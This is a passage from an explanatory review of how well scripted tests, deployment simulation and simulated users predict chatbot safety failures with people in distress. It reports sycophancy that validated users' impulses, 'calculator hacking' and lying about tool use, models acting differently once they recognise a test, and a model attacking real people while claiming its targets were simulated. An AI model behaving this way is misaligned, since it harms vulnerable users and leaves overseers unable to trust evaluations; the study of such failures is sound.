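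The prompts also tested Ash's conversational model alone, while real users had the full product, including the classifier and the banner. This difference could easily affect the result, because the classifier caught 456 of the 800 flagged conversations. The best evidence on how the model does without the classifier's help comes from the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. The model offered crisis resources in 77 of them (96%), but people at risk may have expressed themselves differently in those conversations than in the ones the classifier caught.

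The scripted prompts also represent only one kind of risky conversation. Many are requests for dangerous information, whereas a person in distress may hint at suicidal thoughts without asking for anything. The audit did not measure how often Ash's users made requests like the scripted ones or how Ash replied when they did. It also did not cover eating disorders or substance abuse, on which Ash's first replies were harmful more often (8.4% and 9.9%) than on suicide and self-harm.

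Neither scripted set tests how a model responds when the danger emerges gradually. In a May 2026 follow-up on its work with sensitive conversations, OpenAI calls recognising this kind of risk "a difficult, long-term challenge", because the signs can be spread over many messages. The audit is better suited to detecting it because the judge read whole conversations and had summaries of the user's earlier sessions.

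Users who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse. Someone who plans to ask for dangerous information, or who is ashamed of injuring themselves, might well refuse. The audit also covered only people who had chosen a mental health support app, who may use it differently from how people use a general chatbot.

Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, and a fifth received research funding from it. They published the judge's instructions and the test results, including some unflattering ones, but the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the audit. The company also helped decide what counted as a failure, and an independent team might have chosen to look for harmful content.

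Stamatis and colleagues make a more modest case in the revised version. They first called for continuous checks on real use "rather than limited set benchmark certification". They now recommend audits as a complement to scripted tests and say their method is not yet a fully validated template. This position fits their evidence better, because the prompts showed that Ash's model can produce harmful content, which the audit was not designed to find, and the audit showed that the full product usually directs people at risk to help.

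The study also can't show whether scripted tests correctly rank chatbots by safety. Seven models were tested, but only Ash's real conversations were audited. Even if Ash did best on the tests, GPT-5 could be safer in real use, and the published data would not show it.

### OpenAI's test scores and production traffic

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Its October report on sensitive conversations compares the model before and after the update, both on difficult test conversations and in production traffic. This gives a rare chance to check whether a scripted test correctly predicted an update's effect in real use.

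The company scored replies against written guidelines it had developed with outside clinicians, and counted how many replies did not fully comply. The table compares the August and October versions of GPT-5. The test failure rates are 100% minus the published compliance scores.

| Subject | Test failures, August | Test failures, October | Fall in the test | Fall in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
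| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests and real use both showed fewer failures after the update in all three areas. The tests came close to the real size of the drop for suicide and self-harm but overstated it for severe symptoms and emotional reliance. In real use, 35% of failures remained for severe symptoms and 20% for emotional reliance, compared with 11% and 6% in the tests.

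Some of the difference is probably because OpenAI picked test cases that its models tended to fail. Replies vary by chance, so a model that did badly on a set of cases will tend to do somewhat better on them the next time, even if nobody has changed it. Picking cases this way makes the old version look worse than it is and exaggerates the improvement. But chance alone could hardly reduce failures from 73% to 8%. The developers may also have concentrated on the kinds of conversation in their tests.

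Tests can understate an improvement too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes two older sets of self-harm prompts, which OpenAI scored only for whether the reply broke its content rules. The share of unsafe replies fell from 12.6% to 6.7% (a 47% fall) on prompts in which users express an intention to harm themselves, and from 19.5% to 11.0% (44%) on requests for self-harm instructions. The fall in traffic was larger, at 65%, but OpenAI attributes it to additional safeguards as well as the new model, and a test of the model alone would miss the safeguards' effect.

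The test and traffic results are also not fully independent, because OpenAI judged both by the same guidelines. A mistake in the guidelines would affect both in the same way. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases. By their ratings, the new model gave 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o on suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on severe symptoms. These figures support the claim of an improvement but can't confirm its size, because GPT-4o is older than the August version of GPT-5. The traffic figures compare different users at different times, and the company did not publish margins of error for them.

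The largest omission in OpenAI's report is the absolute failure rate in real use. The report gives only the percentage fall, and a fall of 65% could mean that failures went from 20% of relevant replies to 7%, or from 0.2% to 0.07%. It therefore shows that difficult test cases can indicate whether an update helped, but not how often ChatGPT still fails a person in distress.

Even the company might find that rate hard to measure. It estimates that about 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary messages would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. If reviewers counted failures among all flagged messages, the harmless ones would make the failure rate look far too low, as the false alarms do in Ash's 0.38%. The harmless messages would not distort the percentage fall if they made up the same share of flagged messages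 before and after the update.

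## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour compared with production traffic

Sycophancy is undue agreement with the user, such as praising a bad plan. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

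### The update that passed its tests

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update generally did well in offline tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of messages. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the A/B test liked it.

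None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, so the episode is weak evidence on whether a sycophancy test would have predicted real behaviour. The A/B test involved real users but also missed the problem, probably because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also started training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes made the model more agreeable. The A/B test relied partly on the same ratings, so it was unlikely to expose the fault.

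Changing the standing instructions, OpenAI's first remedy, can have a large effect. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in scripted conversations. An instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophantic failures from 64.4% to 7.4% of 390 scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But in 110 other scenarios, which check that a model still gives support where it is warranted, Gemini's failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed. A model tested under one set of instructions can therefore behave very differently in a product that uses another.

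OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy results from both an offline test and real traffic. The offline score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy in real replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The offline test matched real traffic more closely than OpenAI's tests for severe psychiatric symptoms and emotional reliance did two months later.

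This is only one comparison, and the live figures were preliminary. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to get low sycophancy scores in conversations resembling real use, so the test may have measured largely what the model had been trained to do. The match doesn't show whether the test would have caught the April update.

### How deployment simulation works

Someone has to think of a failure before they can write a test for it. The OpenAI paper by Williams and colleagues, published in June 2026, evaluates deployment simulation, which starts from ordinary conversations instead. It has five steps:

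1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model, which OpenAI has not yet released, writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. An LLM judge with fixed instructions checks the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
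5. After the release, the same judge checks the new model's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose the woman with the sore calf had asked ChatGPT about jet lag in January. OpenAI could give the same message to a model due for release in March, but she could not answer the new model's questions, so the simulation stops after one reply.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from four successive models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, company accounts and conversations with attached files, so the data leave out, for example, someone who discusses self-harm only in temporary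 chats.

The judge looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing search results. Neither sycophancy nor bad medical advice has its own category, so telling the woman to rest at home would probably not count as a failure. Two categories resemble the mental health failures in OpenAI's 2025 report: reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and encouraging emotional reliance.

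### Two simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two forecasting methods that take less work. The first assumes that nothing changes, so it uses GPT-5.2's real rate of misbehaviour as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The second uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's name for real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses them in its published safety reports, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories.

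Failure rates on hard prompts are far higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to 4.7% of the hard prompts on self-harm, but only about 5 in 100,000 of its replies to real users fell into that category. To convert one rate into the other, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of both:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of unsafe replies to the hard prompts and q is the rate in real use. If α is 1, halving the test failure rate halves the predicted rate in real use. If α is 0, the test score does not affect the forecast. The researchers estimated α and β separately for each category from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's test score to forecast its rate in real use.

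Three models are very few for fitting a line, and in two categories the slope, α, is negative. The published figures give an α of about −0.6 for assistance with violent crime and about −1 for sexual content. In these categories, models that did worse on the hard prompts tended to do better in real use, so a worse test score leads to a forecast of fewer real failures.

A failure rate of zero causes another problem, because its logarithm is undefined. The researchers therefore counted K failures in N replies as a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1). GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the hard prompts on non-violent crime, so the formula gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000 replies, compared with a real rate of 11.4 per 100,000.

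To measure how far off a forecast was, Williams and colleagues divided the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller:

multiplicative error = max(forecast ÷ real rate, real rate ÷ forecast)

If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. Forecasting 1 when the real rate is 2 gives the same error as forecasting 100 when it is 200, so this measure suits rare but dangerous failures.

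### Predicting the direction of change

Nine categories and three releases gave 27 cases in which both hard prompts and simulation could be used to predict whether a failure would become more or less common. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts in 7.

Three of the hard prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. No model ever failed the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time. In the ten cases that did not concern extremism, simulation was right nine times and the hard prompts seven times. The remaining difference comes from two releases in which assistance with violent crime became less common in production, although scores on the hard prompts got worse.

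In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance. Small changes matter less, but a developer doesn't know before a release whether a change will be large or small.

### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's October 2025 report on conversations with people in distress left out absolute failure rates. Williams and colleagues publish these rates for all 20 categories. The table shows eight of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4.

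| Behaviour | Simulation | No change from GPT-5.2 | Hard prompts | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.1 | 3.5 | – | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | – | 32.1 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | – | 206.8 |
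| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | – | 35.2 |

In the first three rows, which are the closest to mental health, assuming no change gave a better forecast than simulation. The largest miss among them was for emotional reliance, where simulation forecast a rate slightly below GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was two and a half times GPT-5.2's. The hard prompts gave the closest forecast for self-harm. Simulation was much better than assuming no change for lying about tools, where the rate had tripled.

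Two of the overall results in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) look better than they are. The correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs, but almost any forecast would correlate well because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others with every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, but assuming no change also gives a median error of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4.

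Simulation showed no advantage in the formal comparison either. It scored better than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur 66% of the time.

That test depends mostly on common behaviours. If the judge flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate was p, the score for the forecast is

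−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) ÷ N

A low score means that the real count was likely under the forecast. Missing by a given factor affects the score far more for a common behaviour than for a rare one. Fabricated facts counted about 700 times as much as self-harm in the comparison, and simulation would have been ahead on average without them. The p-value of 0.66 therefore shows little about how well simulation forecasts the rarer and more dangerous failures.

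Simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Selecting the categories that changed favours simulation, however, because the no-change forecast is off by at least that factor in all 11.

### Why one forecast was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, the model cheats by using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

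To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of real use. Because the users' messages came from the right period, any remaining gap had to come from differences between the simulated system and the real product. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

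Web pages and files also change between the original conversation and the replay. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation and a copy of the code. At first, a model asked to pick the real conversation from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After improvements to the simulation, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, but it doesn't show that the next forecasts for ChatGPT will be accurate.

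Even a perfect simulation would be forecasting a rate that keeps changing. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed between one model and the next. Not all of that weekly variation comes from users, because OpenAI also adjusts its products between releases.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour did better than the forecast of misbehaviour rates. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before the release. However, this is only one success, it was established after the fact, and the behaviour was fairly common.

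### What the researchers registered in advance

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their predictions and methods before they see the results, so that they can't adjust either to fit the results. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. Afterward, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before they first looked at the real rates.

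They then found two mistakes that had favoured simulation. An error in the code had made the hard-prompt forecasts worse than they should have been. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse. The table shows the number of categories in which simulation scored better at each stage.

| Version | Against no change | Against hard prompts |
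|---|---|---|
| March 6, before the release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, after improvements to the simulation | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The final result against the hard prompts is barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers warn against treating it as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts are the only ones OpenAI could have used to decide whether to release GPT-5.4, and they were not significantly better than either simple method. The forecasts got 12 of 13 directions right across three releases, but those for two of the releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were made retrospectively.

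The researchers disclosed all of this, including corrections that weakened their case. They still made the April forecasts without having seen the results, and improving a new method during its first trial is reasonable. But a stronger test would apply a fixed method to several later releases.

### A version with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the study with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish what they wrote. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

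Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is too unreliable to settle which model is safer in any one respect.

An outsider's forecasts would be somewhat worse still. For the dishonesty categories, the judge could read the model's private reasoning, which companies don't normally release. Without it, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance. WildChat's conversations also came from ChatGPT models, so they may be less useful for forecasting how people use another company's chatbot.

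### What the forecasts leave out

Williams and colleagues took their hard prompts from real messages that had caused trouble, rather than inventing vignettes. They consider these prompts a strong form of conventional test. The study shows that selecting difficult cases can mislead even when every message is real. Invented vignettes might predict real rates less well because their wording is artificial, but they could do better in some categories because researchers can choose a balanced set of situations instead of collecting past failures.

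The forecasts cover unsafe replies, not harm to users. As in OpenAI's 2025 comparison, the judge applied the same standard to both sets of replies, so a forecast could look accurate even if the judge was wrong about which replies were unsafe. Nobody followed up with users to find out whether a reply that reinforced a delusion made them worse.

As in the audit of Ash, the rate depends on the denominator. The rate of 3.7 per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm is a share of all replies, but OpenAI estimated in 2025 that only about 50 in 100,000 messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If all the unsafe replies were answers to such messages, about 7% of those answers would be unsafe. This is only a rough illustration, because the two estimates cover different models and periods, and some unsafe replies may follow messages without such signs.

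OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so a failure rarer than that could still happen many times a day. It recommends simulation as a supplement to hostile testing and other searches for rare dangers.

Replaying a single reply may also miss failures that build up over several turns. In the scripted conversations of *FIGS*, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. Simulation can catch some late failures because many of the conversations it replays are already several turns long, but an older model wrote the earlier replies. If the new model would have gradually drawn the user into a delusion over ten replies, simulating only the last one would not show it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary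 experiments, but they were testing the general accuracy of the forecasts, not whether simulation catches gradual failures.

### Evaluation awareness in tests and real conversations

Deployment simulation may have another advantage over invented tests, because models are less likely to recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor check GPT-5.2's reasoning for any mention of oversight, such as what a grader might want.

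| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (school mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

In every group of conventional tests, the copy correctly classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the chatbot or doing homework.

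A transcript can be easy to recognise as a test even if the model that produced it never considered that it was being tested. For example, the copy recognised nearly all of the mathematics questions as tests, but GPT-5.2's reasoning rarely mentioned oversight while it was solving them. Written reasoning may leave out things that influence the model, though, so the lack of such references doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 was unaware of being tested.

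Monitoring a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release, and its results indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

High rates of test recognition would matter little if recognising a test didn't change how models behave. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change whether a model classifies its situation as a test or as real use, then measure how its behaviour changes.

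Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests for agents and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use were those that most often guessed the purpose of the test wrongly. In these experiments, a mistaken guess about the purpose mattered more than recognising the test.

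A small experiment on another company's models had the opposite result. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports adding one line to a task on which Anthropic's models tended to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. They may still be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line gives a clue to the purpose of the test.

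These results don't provide a general way to correct test scores. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use, worse, or the same, and the effect can change between versions. Another LessWrong author, cheema (2026), writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's reports don't resolve this for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company found that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but cheema found little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer.

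Models can also be wrong about being in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security test, tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. In replications, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

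None of these experiments used medical or mental health vignettes. A case history followed by four lettered options is much easier to recognise as a test than a message about a sore leg and jet lag, and its purpose is much easier to guess. Researchers could measure how this knowledge affects a chatbot's answers by giving it the same cases with no explanation, with a statement that it is being tested, and with a statement of what the test measures.

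## Simulated users with mental health problems compared with real users

Deployment simulation replaces only the last reply in a conversation, so it can miss harm that builds up over many turns. Researchers use simulated users to test for such harm because testing with real people would expose someone in a suicidal or psychotic crisis to a chatbot that might make things worse.

### How a multi-turn test works

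In mental health tests, researchers usually work with clinicians to give each simulated user a condition and an aim, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a delusion. The simulated user opens the conversation and responds to each reply until it ends the conversation or reaches a limit. A fixed script can't adapt in this way, so its second message might make no sense after an unexpected reply. An LLM judge then scores the transcript against a rubric, a list of criteria for safe and unsafe behaviour.

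Three tests from 2026 follow this pattern. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, which covers several psychiatric conditions. VERA-MH, from the American mental health company Spring Health, covers suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared its scores with clinicians' judgements. *SAFE-Teen* covers adolescents.

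| | SIM-VAIL | VERA-MH | *SAFE-Teen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 30 profiles | 10 profiles | 983 versions of 106 scenarios |
| Chatbots tested | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Conversations | 810 | 90 | 32,555 |
| Match between judge and clinicians | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Clinicians' realism ratings | Mean 4.15 out of 5 | Median 4 out of 5 for presentation, 3 for communication style | "Very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings, "mostly realistic" in 5 |

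The researchers used different statistics and rating scales, so the figures in the last two rows can't rank the tests.

### SIM-VAIL and the rise in risk over ten turns

Weilnhammer and colleagues created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six aims. The aims were to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, give reassurance, become something the user could depend on, play down the user's symptoms, help with something risky, and glorify an extreme state of mind. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots.

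Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character and to steer the chatbot towards an unsafe reply. A conversation ended when Claude concluded that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. The judge rated, from 1 to 10, how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was.

Scores rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: low risk throughout, a gradual climb, an early jump that lasted, and a rise followed by recovery. At least 518 of the 810 conversations (64%) contained a reply that scored 7 or more.

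The judge scored each exchange separately, so bad replies earlier in a conversation couldn't have influenced its later scores. But the simulated user pushed for a failure the whole time, so the rise doesn't show that chatbots become less safe on their own. To separate the user's influence from that of the chatbot's own earlier replies, the researchers went back to the first reply that scored at least 7. When they made the user's preceding message calmer, the chatbot's new reply was much safer. When they instead replaced the bad reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower. The published test statistics imply that the effect of calming the user's message was roughly four times as strong as the immediate effect of replacing the reply, relative to how much each effect varied between conversations.

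The measured risk therefore depends heavily on what the simulated user writes. If real users push less hard than Claude did, they will see fewer failures. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover every kind of patient. This limited coverage is a reason to expect other kinds of failure, but it doesn't make 64% a minimum for real conversations, since most real users aren't trying to provoke an unsafe reply.

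The study also did not fully test whether using Claude models to play the users and judge the replies favored Claude chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. When GPT-5 filled both roles instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.90. The researchers conclude that using related models did not cause its lead, but they report no such repeat for the other eight chatbots, so the 1.90 and the 3.02 come from different tests. In a separate check, judges gave their own replies lower scores than other judges gave those replies.

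The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that the first version had little human validation. One referee objected that it relied entirely on simulated conversations and automated scoring. Another noted that people in recent tragedies had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, far more than ten. In response to the first objection, the researchers had 27 doctors rate a sample of exchanges. The doctors' ratings of the chatbots correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41. The judge was thus about as reliable as a single doctor, but the doctors agreed only weakly about what was unsafe.

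The doctors rated 80% of the simulated messages as broadly plausible or genuine. They saw one message and one reply at a time, so they could not judge whether a real person would have escalated in the same way over ten exchanges. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist.

### VERA-MH and users who hide their suicidal thoughts

The ten user profiles in the VERA-MH study differed in suicide risk and in how openly the user would talk about it. Three language models took turns playing these users in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, responded supportively and stayed within the proper limits of an AI system.

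The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. That is high for such a subjective task, but all the clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric. When two clinicians disagreed, most often one gave the best rating and the other gave the worst. The judge flagged 77% to 85% of the 106 cases that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on the model used as judge.

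Clinicians recorded a failure to flag risk in only 4 of 270 ratings, but in 144 (53%) the chatbot had not properly checked whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. A test that measured only whether chatbots recognized risk would not have detected these inadequate checks.

The simulated users did not reliably come across as their profiles specified. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and most of the mismatched ratings were too low. Their ratings of openness matched only 36.5% of the time, close to the one in three expected from random guessing among three levels. Either the models didn't play reticent people as instructed or the clinicians couldn't recognise reticence from a transcript. Either way, the study can't show how well chatbots respond to people who hide suicidal thoughts, who are probably the hardest to help.

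Bentley and colleagues have since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already written, which seems to make them less repetitive. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version with 100 personas. These changes may have made the simulated users more like real users, but the published ratings apply only to the older version.

### SAFE-Teen and the teenager who declines help

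*SAFE-Teen* has the most useful design of the three for finding out how a user's behaviour affects a chatbot. When a chatbot suggested outside help, such as talking to a parent, the researchers continued the conversation in two copies, one in which the teenager agreed and one in which the teenager declined. They also made copies when the chatbot refused a request, and had the teenager accept the refusal, rephrase the request or use emotional pressure. They did something similar when the chatbot asked about something the teenager had not yet revealed.

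When the teenager declined help, the rate of failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points, and 17 of the 18 chatbots did worse. Failure rates on substance misuse, mental health diagnosis and medication rose by 10 to 12 points when the teenager pushed back after a refusal. How much the teenager disclosed mattered less. Some chatbots wrote in their reasoning that the teenager didn't want to tell anyone and that the chatbot should therefore stop suggesting it, which may explain the effect of declining help.

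The researchers also ran every scenario with added instructions that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first. With these instructions, declining help raised dependence failures by only 1.6 points. But chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where the criterion applied, the same rate as without the instructions.

A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the scenario's roughly nine versions, so the overall failure rates, 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them, are not shares of conversations. In the comparison of teenagers who accepted and declined help, each version counted separately. The failure rates without the instructions were 19.9% for those who accepted help and 23.7% for those who declined it.

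Comparing two copies of one conversation also reduces the error from an unrealistic simulator. If the simulated teenager writes too neatly in both copies, much of that error cancels out when researchers subtract one failure rate from the other. Predicting failures in real use would still require knowing how often real teenagers decline help. For example, if half of the simulated teenagers declined but 90% of real ones did, the test would understate dependence failures by about 7 points (0.4 × 17.6), even if the conversations were otherwise perfectly realistic. Clinicians judged how realistic the simulated teenagers were, but no real teenagers did.

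### How simulated messages differ from real ones

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) directly compared simulated users with real ones. Their method, RealSim, starts from 1,001 real conversations in two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-1M. The conversations cover 16 subjects, and 62 are about mental health. A language model summarised what each user was trying to do, and seven simulators then pursued the same goals in conversations with GPT-4o mini.

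One simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages. The other six were general models told to play either "a human user" or a short persona tailored to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes. The last two columns of the table show how much the simulated users differed from real ones in the feedback they gave and the personal details they revealed, where 0 means no difference.

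| User | Words per conversation | Error rate (grammar checker) | Difference in feedback | Difference in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 9.2 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, tailored | 524 | 3.0 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 9.9 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored | 2,102 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
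| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 2.0 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, tailored | 412 | 2.0 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The six general models wrote 2 to 14 times as many words as real people. Simulated users also tended to praise the chatbot more, express joy more often and reveal more about their relationships, past and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to talk to, so tests that rely on them may be too optimistic.

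Tailored personas made all three general models wordier and less like real people in what they revealed. This is worrying for mental health tests, which use far more detailed personas. A model given a full psychiatric history may mention much of it, whereas a real person might type one vague line.

The comparison has limits. The real conversations are a few years old, and the researchers used only the part of WildChat labelled non-toxic, which may leave out some of the most disturbing exchanges. The real users were also talking to chatbots other than GPT-4o mini, and people may praise a worse chatbot less. Most of the results combine all 16 subjects, so they may not apply to someone in distress.

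The study also did not measure whether the chatbot performed better with simulated users. In mental health tests, simulated users could make the failure rate too low or too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The rate comes out too low when simulated users reveal too much, because danger is then easier to spot, and it goes up when they are instructed to provoke the chatbot, as in SIM-VAIL.

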